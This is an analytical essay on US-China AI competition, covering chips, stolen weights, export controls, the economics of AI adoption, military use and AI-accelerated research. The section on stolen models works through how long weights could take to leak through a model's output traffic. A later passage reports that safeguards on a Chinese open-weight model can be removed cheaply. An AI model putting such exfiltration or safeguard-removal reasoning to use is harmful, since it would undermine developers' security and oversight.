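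In a war between the United States and China, each side could hit the other's data centers with missiles. Both have nuclear weapons, so neither would attack the other's territory lightly. Sabotage, hacking and strikes on data centers in third countries seem more likely, which makes data centers at home safer than those abroad.

### Stolen models

A trained model, unlike a data center, can be stolen because it is a file of gigabytes or terabytes. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim called stealing weights a shortcut, because the thief gets the result of a training run that may have needed tens of thousands of chips. The thief also skips the months of work that research or distillation would take.

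A stolen model, like a leaked method, is worth less to China than it would be to country B, because China has far fewer chips to run it on. Heim gives the example of a country that can serve only one million users instead of ten million because it is short of chips.

Heim also argues that leaks of American methods and models completely undermine export controls. By Heim's own reasoning, this is an overstatement, because the controls would still limit how many people could use a stolen model. They would be less effective against uses that need only a few copies of it, such as finding a flaw in important software.

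The more widely a company deploys a model, the harder the weights are to protect. One defense is to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold them. A rack that produces 400,000 tokens per second, at four bytes per token, sends out only about 1.6 megabytes of text per second. If a thief hid stolen data in 1% of that traffic, copying a 500-gigabyte model, the size of Kimi K2.6, would take about a year. With access to a thousand racks, the thief could do it in under nine hours.

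Tighter security can also slow research. Heim thinks AI companies could begin with cheap measures that wouldn't hinder researchers. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, worries that secret laboratories would struggle to attract foreign researchers and would stop colleagues from sharing ideas. He also doubts that any organization can keep all its secrets from China indefinitely. If he is right, an algorithmic lead could vanish overnight, unlike a lead in installed chips. Smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, but that took years and did not reduce the number in American data centers.

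A developer can also give up control of a model by publishing its weights. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China described the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. An American AI company had found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and users can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Once people have downloaded the model, neither Zhipu nor the Chinese government can take it back.

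### Rented chips

Renting computing power gives a company capacity without improving its algorithms, the opposite of stealing a model. By ChinaTalk's median estimate, Chinese organizations could use about a million H100-equivalents outside China, more than a third of their total. If they lost access to all the chips abroad, the American advantage in compute would rise from about five to one to nearly eight to one.

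Cruzes distinguishes legal control of data and models from the practical ability to run them. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can own its model and still lose the ability to run it there if the Malaysian government or an American owner of the data center ends the arrangement. The company also has to put its weights on somebody else's machines, where they could be stolen. Theft matters little to a developer that publishes its weights, but it would matter a lot to one that keeps them secret to protect a lead.

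### American companies and Chinese models

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. It told the two House committees that the models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and close to the frontier.

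The committees' Republican chairmen compare Chinese AI models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone companies kept buying the equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen warn that removing the models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions, as Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

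The companies' evidence suggests that most of this dependence is milder. DoorDash, which had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, estimated that replacing one that was part of a larger system could take six months, but that it could stop most other uses almost immediately. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if relations with the developer break down.

The company would lose access to newer versions. If better methods cut the cost of a given task by 3x to 9x a year, a model six months out of date costs 1.7 to 3 times as much to run as a current one. Most businesses could put up with that while they switched.

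The chairmen have a stronger case when companies don't know which model they are using. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer discovered it. Customers can't plan to replace a model they don't know they are using. The chairmen also warn that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary tests may miss, which would be a problem even if new versions remained available.

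China seems to have gained little directly from this so far. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so most of the savings stayed with American companies. The chairmen expect developers to start charging, and some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But a developer can't charge much more than it would cost the customer to switch to the next best model, and switching seems to cost very little for most of DoorDash's uses.

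### China's draft export controls

China could also stop its developers from sharing their best models. Officials began discussing restrictions in June 2026, with options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

The draft China published on October 16 was closer to the mild end of that range. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data and behind agents that serve defense or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. It would also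 ban exports of some designs for stacked AI chips. On October 22, an account linked to state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad, but not using them through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The developer can cut off an API customer at any moment, but a customer who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model.

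If the rules pushed foreign customers from downloading models to using APIs, China would gain more control over those customers, but its developers would have to serve them with their own scarce chips or rent more chips abroad. A country with little deployment capacity therefore has a reason to give its models away, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, even if it would prefer to control who uses them.

### Countries that import both models and chips

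Most countries have neither frontier models nor the means to make advanced chips, but they can still benefit from AI. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has the highest adoption in Microsoft's ranking, although it needed years of diplomacy to persuade the United States to sell it the best chips. An importing country benefits from the time its workers save and the better services they provide, while paying foreign suppliers for the models and machines. If several suppliers compete, prices stay closer to cost and the importer keeps more of the gain.

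The damage from a cutoff depends on what the country imports:

| Import | What a cutoff would stop | What the country would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Models through an API | The service, immediately | The option of another supplier |
| Open-weight models on its own chips | New versions | A working model |
| Open-weight models on rented foreign chips | The service, until it finds other chips | The weights |
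| Chips for its own data centers | Replacements and expansion | Several years of slowly shrinking capacity |

Models are easier to replace than chips. A bank that loses access to an American model can switch to a downloaded Chinese one, perhaps with worse results. A country that loses all its rented chips can't run either model, and other suppliers may have no spare capacity. The loss would be worst for firms that depend most on AI, especially if they have let go of the people who used to do the work.

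A country could insure itself by keeping copies of open-weight models and enough chips at home to run essential services. Epoch AI estimates that 100 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips could serve more than a million short conversations at once with a model like Kimi K2.6. That might be enough to keep basic services going in a small country. The same racks could run only about 30,000 agents with long inputs, so an economy that relied on millions of AI workers would still lose nearly all of them.

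## Whether more deployment brings more economic gain

Premise 3 is that a country's economic gain grows with the amount of AI it runs. But a country can have plenty of chips, power them and keep them secure, and still gain little if its firms don't know how to use them. The main historical support for the premise comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

### Ding's three industrial revolutions

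Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer. Ding told The Wire China that these technologies keep improving for a long time, have uses in many industries, and take full effect only when other technologies change to fit them. Factories, for example, got the full benefit of electricity only after their owners replaced the central steam engine and its shafts and belts with a separate motor for each machine. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of the book in the IMF's magazine, the electrical generator dates from 1871, but industry didn't electrify widely until decades later.

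Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which gives the credit for a country's rise to fast-growing new industries. In that theory, a country that is first in such an industry can export at monopoly prices until its rivals catch up, and can invest the profits at home. Ding thinks the slow spread of a general-purpose technology through thousands of ordinary firms matters more, and supports this with three cases:

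| Period | Result | The industries people noticed | What Ding thinks decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 to 1840 | Britain became the leading economy | Cotton textiles | Cheap iron and machines, used across industry |
| 1870 to 1914 | The United States overtook Britain | Chemicals, in which Britain and Germany were ahead | Interchangeable parts |
| 1960 to about 2000 | Japan failed to overtake the United States | Consumer electronics and semiconductor components, dominated by Japan | Computers |

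In 1870 the United States was far from the scientific frontier. It pulled ahead because its manufacturers, from gunmakers to bicycle makers, learned to make precise, interchangeable parts. Japan reached about 90% of American productivity before stalling in the 1990s. It sold electronics worldwide, but its own firms were slower than American firms to use computers.

Ding emphasizes skill as the mechanism. A new general-purpose technology needs many ordinary engineers who can fit it into a particular factory or office. Britain's mechanics had high average technical literacy, and the United States trained mechanical engineers at public universities across the country. In the computer age, American universities quickly built up computer science as a discipline and attracted students from abroad, while Japan trained too few software engineers.

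In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Ding by ChinaTalk's Schneider, co-host Teddy Collins made a good point: having skilled workers is different from being willing to rebuild a workplace around a new technology. Ding agreed, and said that skills are easier to compare across industries. But willingness can matter a lot. Schneider quoted the historian Elting Morison, who argued that everything was in place for ironmakers to switch to steel in 1857, but they held back for decades, partly to protect their customs and positions.

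Schneider also doubted that AI would take as long to spread as earlier technologies, because the United States already has a national market and plenty of investors looking for new technology to fund. Another advantage is that many firms can start using AI on the computers they already own.

Three cases are also too few to separate the effect of skills from the effects of other differences between these countries. Ding acknowledges, for example, that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stagnation.

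### Whether China is bad at spreading technology

Ding thinks China trails the United States by more in spreading new technology than in inventing it, contrary to the common assumption that the United States invents things and China puts them to use. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding's testimony to a Senate committee, divided the indicators in a 2020 global ranking into two groups. One group measures innovation, such as research spending by a country's top three firms, and the other measures diffusion, or how well new technology spreads, such as links between universities and businesses. China's average world rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to the American average of 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States.

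In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. In 2020 and 2021, the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

All of these figures predate ChatGPT, and the count of universities is a weak measure of adoption, because an engineer can set up AI in a warehouse without any contact with published researchers. In the same testimony, Ding stood by an earlier claim that Chinese language models were years rather than months behind. That was too pessimistic about China, since Epoch AI has found an average lag of seven months since 2023.

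Ding's explanation has held up better than the rankings. Technology spreads quickly in China when the government can order its adoption, as with high-speed rail, or when it is a cheap consumer product, such as mobile payments. Expensive business software has spread more slowly, partly because Chinese firms have less money to spend than American ones. If this explanation is right, chatbots should catch on quickly in China, but factories and offices may take longer to reorganize around AI.

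Ding's history supports the deployment argument less than it seems to, because Ding writes about adoption, while Heim's essay is mostly about compute. A country can have one without the other. Singapore has far less compute than the United States, but the share of working-age people who use AI is almost twice as high there. Japan dominated the market for important chip components and still fell behind in using computers, which is a warning to any country that relies on its lead in chips.

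### Why output rises less than AI use

Suppose a firm's staff spend ten hours on each job, three writing a report and seven interviewing people, checking the facts and getting approval. If AI writes the report instantly, each job still takes seven hours. The firm can do 10 / 7, or about 1.43, times as many jobs with the same staff, and more compute for writing reports won't raise that number.

More generally, if AI can do a share f of the work and does it s times as fast as people did, then

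speed of the whole chain = 1 / ( (1 − f) + f / s )

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that people start the next job as soon as they finish the last. If the employees who used to write reports can't do interviews, the firm gains less.

The formula shows what country B gets from having seven times as much compute as country A. Suppose A has enough compute to do the AI's share of the work ten times as fast as people, and B has enough to do it 70 times as fast:

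| Share of the work AI can do | Highest possible speed | Country A | Country B | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43x | 1.37x | 1.42x | 4% |
| 50% | 2x | 1.82x | 1.97x | 8% |
| 90% | 10x | 5.3x | 8.9x | 68% |
| 99% | 100x | 9.2x | 41x | 4.5 times as fast |
| 100% | No limit | 10x | 70x | 7 times as fast |

The number of virtual employees can therefore rise in proportion to compute, as Heim claims, while the economic gain hardly rises. The gain is proportional to compute only if AI can do the entire job.

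Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They write its output as

Y = A × ( ∫ Xᵢ^ρ di )^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

Here Xᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines do, and A is the general level of technology. The integral adds up all the tasks. Because ρ is negative, a shortage of one task lowers total output, and even a huge surplus of another can't fully make up for it. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), measures how well one task can replace another, and it is below one in this model. If σ were zero, tasks couldn't replace each other at all, just as extra wheels don't help a car that has no engine.

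If machines do unlimited work on a share β of tasks and all the workers move to the rest, output rises by a factor of (1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ)). With 30% of tasks automated, the factor is again 1.43 if the elasticity σ is zero, and 2.04 if it is 0.5. The report-writing example therefore gives the smallest gain, and an economy that can rearrange its work gains more.

In the model, a sector can also make enormous progress and yet become less important to growth, because as machines make its product cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on whatever is still expensive. The economist William Baumol described this in 1967 as a cost disease. In one of Aghion and colleagues' scenarios, machines end up doing almost everything, but workers still earn about two-thirds of national income because the few tasks left to them are essential and scarce.

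An economy can get vastly more computing power without growing any faster. According to Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of an essay by the economist Charles Jones, an ordinary desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at roughly 2% a year. Computers may still have helped, since growth might have slowed without them.

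Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labor, which would account for half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%. This matches an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 if the other half of the inputs stays the same. An elasticity of 0.5 would raise the gain to 100%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for an economy full of capable AI. GDP would also exclude some benefits, such as longer and healthier lives if AI speeds up medical research.

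*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did. The estimate is preliminary and relies partly on ChatGPT to identify when machines took over each task. If it is even roughly right, running more AI on the same tasks matters much less than extending AI to new ones.

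### What American firms have gained so far

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% do. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. These surveys can't show how large the effect was, and a manager may not know whether a good year was due to AI. But the results suggest that starting to use AI is much easier than making money from it.

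Software is a good place to look for larger gains, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many of the people who seemed not to be using AI in the same year may have been using it privately. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, to agents that work alone until they finish a task. With all the tools combined, output rose much less at each later stage:

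| What the developers produced | Change after adopting all the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8x |
| Changes submitted for review ("pull requests") | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Finished releases | 1.3x |

The often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity refers to commits. Releases rose by only 30%, about what Amdahl's law gives if AI did 23% of the work instantly. An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 best fits the whole pattern, so extra code was a poor substitute for the human effort needed to review and release it.

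Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps had appeared in four large app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. The apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

These results come from observing developers who chose to adopt AI, so some of the difference could have other causes. For example, developers may have adopted an agent just as they started a busy project. The researchers checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They couldn't see most of the software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

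*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The records cover meetings and progress on projects as well as code. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

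The 30% rise in their study is much smaller than the 17-fold rise in the GitHub study, probably because many employees at a firm that buys an AI tool hardly use it. But in both studies, human code review became the bottleneck. If a country gave these firms seven times as much compute to write code, the queue for review would grow even longer.

### How much AI China uses

The Chinese government is pushing hard for AI adoption. Its AI Plus program, which the State Council set out in August 2025, aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Local governments are helping small firms pay for AI with vouchers and loans for tokens, according to Xinhua's *생산·유통·응용까지...작은 토큰으로 여는 거대한 AI 생태계* (2026). Guangdong province and the city of Hefei have also built platforms that match firms in need of computing with data centers that have spare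 capacity.

These policies fit Ding's theory fairly well. Ding has mentioned vouchers for small companies as a way to spread technology, and thinks local governments handle a changing technology better than a central plan does. But a subsidy for tokens makes AI cheaper to run without training anyone to use it.

Chinese officials like to measure progress in tokens. The country's daily use rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, a more than thousandfold increase, according to *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (Jiang, 2026). By June the figure was above 500 trillion, according to *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (TechNode, 2026). That would be about 350,000 tokens a day for every person in China. Use may have more than tripled in three months, or the two figures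 could cover different sets of companies. State media were still quoting 140 trillion in August.

A count of tokens shows how much text the models process, and so roughly how much demand they create for chips. It shows little about how many people use AI or what they gain from it. *The PRC’s Token Economy Takes Shape*, from the Jamestown Foundation, cites an estimate from the Chinese bank CITIC that an agent uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens for one task as a chatbot uses in a session. If a tenth of all tasks moved from chatbots to agents that used 50 times as many tokens, token use would rise almost sixfold even if the number of tasks stayed the same. The count also wouldn't show whether the agents did those tasks better.

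In early 2026, many people in China took up "lobster farming", which meant running an open-source agent called OpenClaw around the clock. This used a lot of tokens, and some of the agents' work was probably useful. A factory camera that spots defects might use far fewer tokens and save more money.

Figures from OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to many models, are even less suitable for measuring adoption in China. By late July 2026, Chinese models had processed more tokens on OpenRouter than American ones for 13 weeks in a row, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). But OpenRouter serves customers worldwide, so an American startup that uses a Chinese model adds to the Chinese total.

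Industrial figures are more useful. The chief engineer of China's industry ministry reported that more than 30% of manufacturers with yearly sales above 20 million yuan (about $3 million) use AI. The official also said that AI visual inspection has made quality checks over six times as efficient as human ones, and that industrial models have shortened preclinical development of some new drugs by 40%. The government is reporting its own successes here, and a drug that finishes preclinical research sooner must still go through clinical trials, which can be a bottleneck.

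China's 30% isn't directly comparable with the American 25%. The Chinese figure covers only larger manufacturers, while the American one covers businesses in general, most of which are small. China could be behind, level or ahead. But there is no sign that having far less compute has kept Chinese firms from trying AI.

According to the ministry, China's computing facilities were running at 71.4% of capacity in June 2026, even though AI companies were complaining of a shortage. This might mean many chips were in the wrong place or of the wrong kind, which would explain the matching platforms. The figure doesn't prove that firms lacked uses for the chips, since facilities need spare capacity for busy hours and it covers ordinary computing as well as AI.

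### Fielding AI in the military

Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute makes a military version of the argument in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He starts from "idea fluidity", the spread of new AI methods within weeks or months through papers, open models and researchers who change jobs. He argues that an army therefore gains little from discovering a method first, and that the advantage goes to the country that can get it to its forces fastest.

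Dotterrer compares AI with nuclear weapons. Physicists have understood fission for nearly a century, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because governments can restrict access to enriched uranium. AI chips are much harder to restrict, since companies sell them all over the world.

According to Dotterrer, fielding AI quickly takes compute, skilled people and an organization that can act fast. Some of the compute has to be on ships and aircraft and at forward bases, because more chips in a distant data center don't help if an enemy cuts the connection. The people need to understand both AI and military operations. The US Army trains officers in both, but those in its AI Scholars program have worse chances of promotion than other officers, so the Army risks losing them.

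Delays in putting a model into service can cancel a lead in research. Suppose China takes seven months to match a new American model. If the US military then takes nine months to put its model into service and China's military takes one, Chinese forces would have the capability a month before American forces. The Department of Defense has ordered its services to integrate commercial models within 30 days of public release, which would prevent this if they met the deadline.

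Dotterrer overstates how freely ideas spread by claiming that frontier labs publish detailed reports on their methods. OpenAI stopped doing this with GPT-4. Open models follow closed ones within months, so the argument still holds for abilities found in models that anyone can download, but it is weaker for a model that a government keeps to itself.

The war with Iran shows that speed carries risks. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a November 2026 Newsweek article. A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon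 had not released its findings by late November, so nobody outside it can say with confidence what part AI played.

If the press reports are right, this was the same kind of bottleneck as code review, with far worse consequences. Software can suggest targets faster than people can confirm what is inside a building today. If a team needs an hour to check each target, checking 1,000 in a day takes about 42 teams working without a break. An army with fewer teams has to strike fewer targets or check them less carefully. Commanders in a war are under pressure not to leave targets waiting for review, as a company can with code. An army that measures its progress only by how fast it fields software would count Maven as a success.

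### Whether compute or adoption is the limit now

American and Chinese AI companies have turned customers away because they lack chips, so compute limits how much AI work customers can buy. The steps that people still do seem to limit how much that work adds to output. In the studies of programmers, firms finished little extra work even though their programmers had AI.

Firms can have good reason to pay for more compute even when it raises total output by only a small percentage. In the example where AI does 30% of the work, doubling country A's compute raises output by only about 2%, but 2% of the American economy is roughly $600 billion a year. Long queues for chips therefore don't show that more chips would transform the economy.

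For now, adoption seems to limit economic gains more than compute does in both countries. Three-quarters of American businesses don't use AI, and most of the companies in McKinsey's survey see no effect on profit. These businesses would gain more from working out which tasks to give AI and how to check the results than from getting more compute.

Capable agents could change this by taking over the steps that delay the rest of the work. The GitHub study already shows signs of this. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and autocomplete and agents together raised them by 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve the human bottlenecks. An agent that could review code as reliably as a senior engineer would remove the main obstacle at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. It would also use a lot of compute, so the shortage of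 chips would matter more.

Agents may need less reorganization too. A firm that installs ordinary software has to change how its employees work, but it could give an agent the same instructions, documents and deadlines that it gives a remote colleague. If that works well, a country could adopt AI about as fast as it could add the capacity to run it, and the difference between Ding's argument and Heim's would shrink.

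Economists and AI researchers disagree about how soon AI might speed up economic growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these bottleneck tasks. In the model that Jones built with Tonetti, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth explodes around 2060 if the whole economy becomes as easy to automate as the computer industry has been.

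Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that this approach assumes a long tail of tasks will be slow to automate, as in the past. Earlier machines each did only a few things, so engineers had to automate tasks more or less one by one. A sufficiently general AI could learn many of the remaining tasks at once, and the elasticity would stop mattering once no weak links were left. This objection seems right for work done on a computer, but it is less convincing for work that needs robots, clinical trials or a signature from someone who can be held responsible.

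In the thought experiment, which lead is worth more can change as agents improve. Suppose A's newer model can do 60% of the work and B's can do 50%. If A has enough compute to run its model at ten times human speed, its economy runs at 2.17 times its old pace. B has seven times as much compute as A, but its economy runs at only 1.97 times its old pace. A's better model outweighs B's extra chips, at least until B's model catches up. But if A's model can do 95% of the work and B's can do 90%, with the same compute as before, B's economy runs 28% faster than A's.

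## When being slightly ahead decides the outcome

Premise 4 is that being months ahead decides the outcome in few uses of AI. There are three main reasons to doubt it. Some tasks are too hard for a slightly older model, no matter how many copies are run. Others, such as finding a flaw in important software, need so few copies that a country's stock of chips hardly matters. And if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could keep growing.

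### Tasks a weaker model can't do

Suppose country A's model solves a hard problem 60% of the time, and country B's solves it 5% of the time. B can let its model try again and again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5%, the chance of at least one success reaches 60% after about 18 tries. If a try uses the same amount of compute in both countries, B needs about 18 times as much compute as A for each problem. It has only seven times as much, which would give it seven tries and a 30% chance.

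| How often B's model succeeds | Tries needed to match A's 60% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 18 |
| 1% | 92 |
| 0.1% | 916 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

B's extra compute makes up for its weaker model only if that model succeeds at least 12% of the time. The gap between real models may put the weaker one near that threshold. By CAISI's measurements, GPT-5.5 has about 12 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 60% of the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 11% of the time and need eight tries to match GPT-5.5's success rate. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 95% of the time, four tries would be enough.

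All this assumes that somebody can tell which answer is right. Eighteen tries with a 5% chance of success each produce about one correct answer and 17 wrong ones. A programmer can run each answer through tests, but some answers are much harder to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on a weakened version of a standard cipher. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. If a weaker model had produced 18 such attacks and only one worked, those researchers could have spent more than a year checking them to find it.

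The formula also assumes that a model with a 5% success rate has a 5% chance of success on every try, whatever the problem. If the model instead always solves the same 5% of problems and never solves the rest, more tries are useless. Real models are probably somewhere in between, so 18 tries is the best case for B.

A small difference in reliability at each step can make a large difference to success on a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes the task correctly 61% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 97% of the time does so only 5% of the time. But if the weaker model can check each step before going on, it only has to repeat the steps it got wrong, and it finishes in about 103 steps on average, 3% more than if it had made no mistakes. So a weaker model may only need better checks along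 the way to complete a task that looks out of reach.

Some jobs are still too hard for every model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. For jobs like these, neither a slightly better model nor a million extra copies helps yet. The first country with a model that meets the standard will be the only one able to use AI for the job for a while.

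It is hard to say how much of the economy depends on the newest model. Summarizing customer support cases, as Airbnb does with a Chinese model, clearly doesn't need it. When writing code that has to pass tests, a model can often try repeatedly. Repeated tries are less practical for legal advice and business strategy, because checking an answer can take a lawyer or manager almost as long as working it out, and they are impossible on a phone call with an angry customer.

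The cost of checking answers can make the best model worth a large premium. Suppose checking each answer takes $10 of an employee's time, and the firm keeps trying until it gets a correct one. On average, it checks 1.7 answers with the 60% model, at a cost of $17, and 20 with the 5% model, at a cost of $200. Even if the weaker model were free, the firm could pay up to $110 per try for the better one without spending more overall.

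Some buyers seem to settle for cheaper models, while others pay for the best. Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models partly for their low price. But in *Dylan Patel*, an interview with the chip analyst of that name, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic earn more from each unit of compute than others do, and can therefore outbid everyone else for it. Those higher earnings would be hard to explain if most buyers thought an older model was good enough.

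Still, B is shut out for only a few months. Suppose the gain from drug design is proportional to the work done, and B's model catches up after seven months. B then puts seven times as many workers on the problem and overtakes A's total output in about five weeks. A's head start matters much more if there are only a few good drugs to find, because A could patent them before B begins. In most industries, though, a firm that is seven months late can still enter the market.

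### Attacks that need only a few copies

An intelligence agency that wants to read a rival's messages may need only one exploitable flaw in the rival's software, and it doesn't need millions of AI workers to find one.

The best public example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme, the kind of method software uses to check that a message or website is genuine. A team that included researchers at Leiden University designed HAWK to stay secure even against future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher who wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took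 about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices.

That is very little compute for a country. At Colossus 2's cost of about $6,980 a year per H100-equivalent, $100,000 pays for around 2,100 H100-equivalents for 60 hours. Chinese organizations can use more than a thousand times as many. The attack on the weakened cipher took a billion tokens of output. By Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6, one rack of Nvidia chips could generate that many in little more than a day, even with long inputs, though Mythos may well be a larger model.

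The quality of the model mattered far more. Anthropic notes that only a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. A country a year behind could probably have used all its chips on HAWK and found nothing.

This attack put nobody in danger, because HAWK was not in use and its larger keys remain impractical to break. Anthropic also told the designers in June, before publishing the result on July 28. Defense is supposed to work this way: whoever finds a flaw tells the people responsible, and they repair it before anyone can exploit it.

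A government that finds a flaw in a rival's software may keep it secret, leaving the rival to find it with a weaker model. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 turned known flaws into working attacks less than half as often as the top American models did, so it would also be worse at judging which flaws are dangerous. Even when defenders know about a flaw, they need time to fix it. According to Anthropic, AI now finds so many bugs that the people who confirm and fix them struggle to keep up.

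Deployment capacity helps defense more than attack. An attacker can succeed with one flaw, while a defender has to check everything it runs, from banks to power plants, which takes many copies of a model. Once B's model can find a given kind of flaw, B can check seven times as much software as A can.

For espionage, a short lead in algorithms can be worth more than a large lead in chips, even though rivals reach the same ability within months. An agency that copies a rival's weapon designs in the third month still has them in the seventh, when the rival repairs the flaw that let the agency in. But I doubt a few months of better hacking would settle a contest between two nuclear powers.

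### AI that speeds up AI research

AI developers use their own models to build the next ones. If a better model makes research faster, the leader gets its next improvement sooner, and that improvement speeds up research again. People call this recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it becomes very fast.

The best outside evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x if it includes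 other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. They all now think that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before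 2028.

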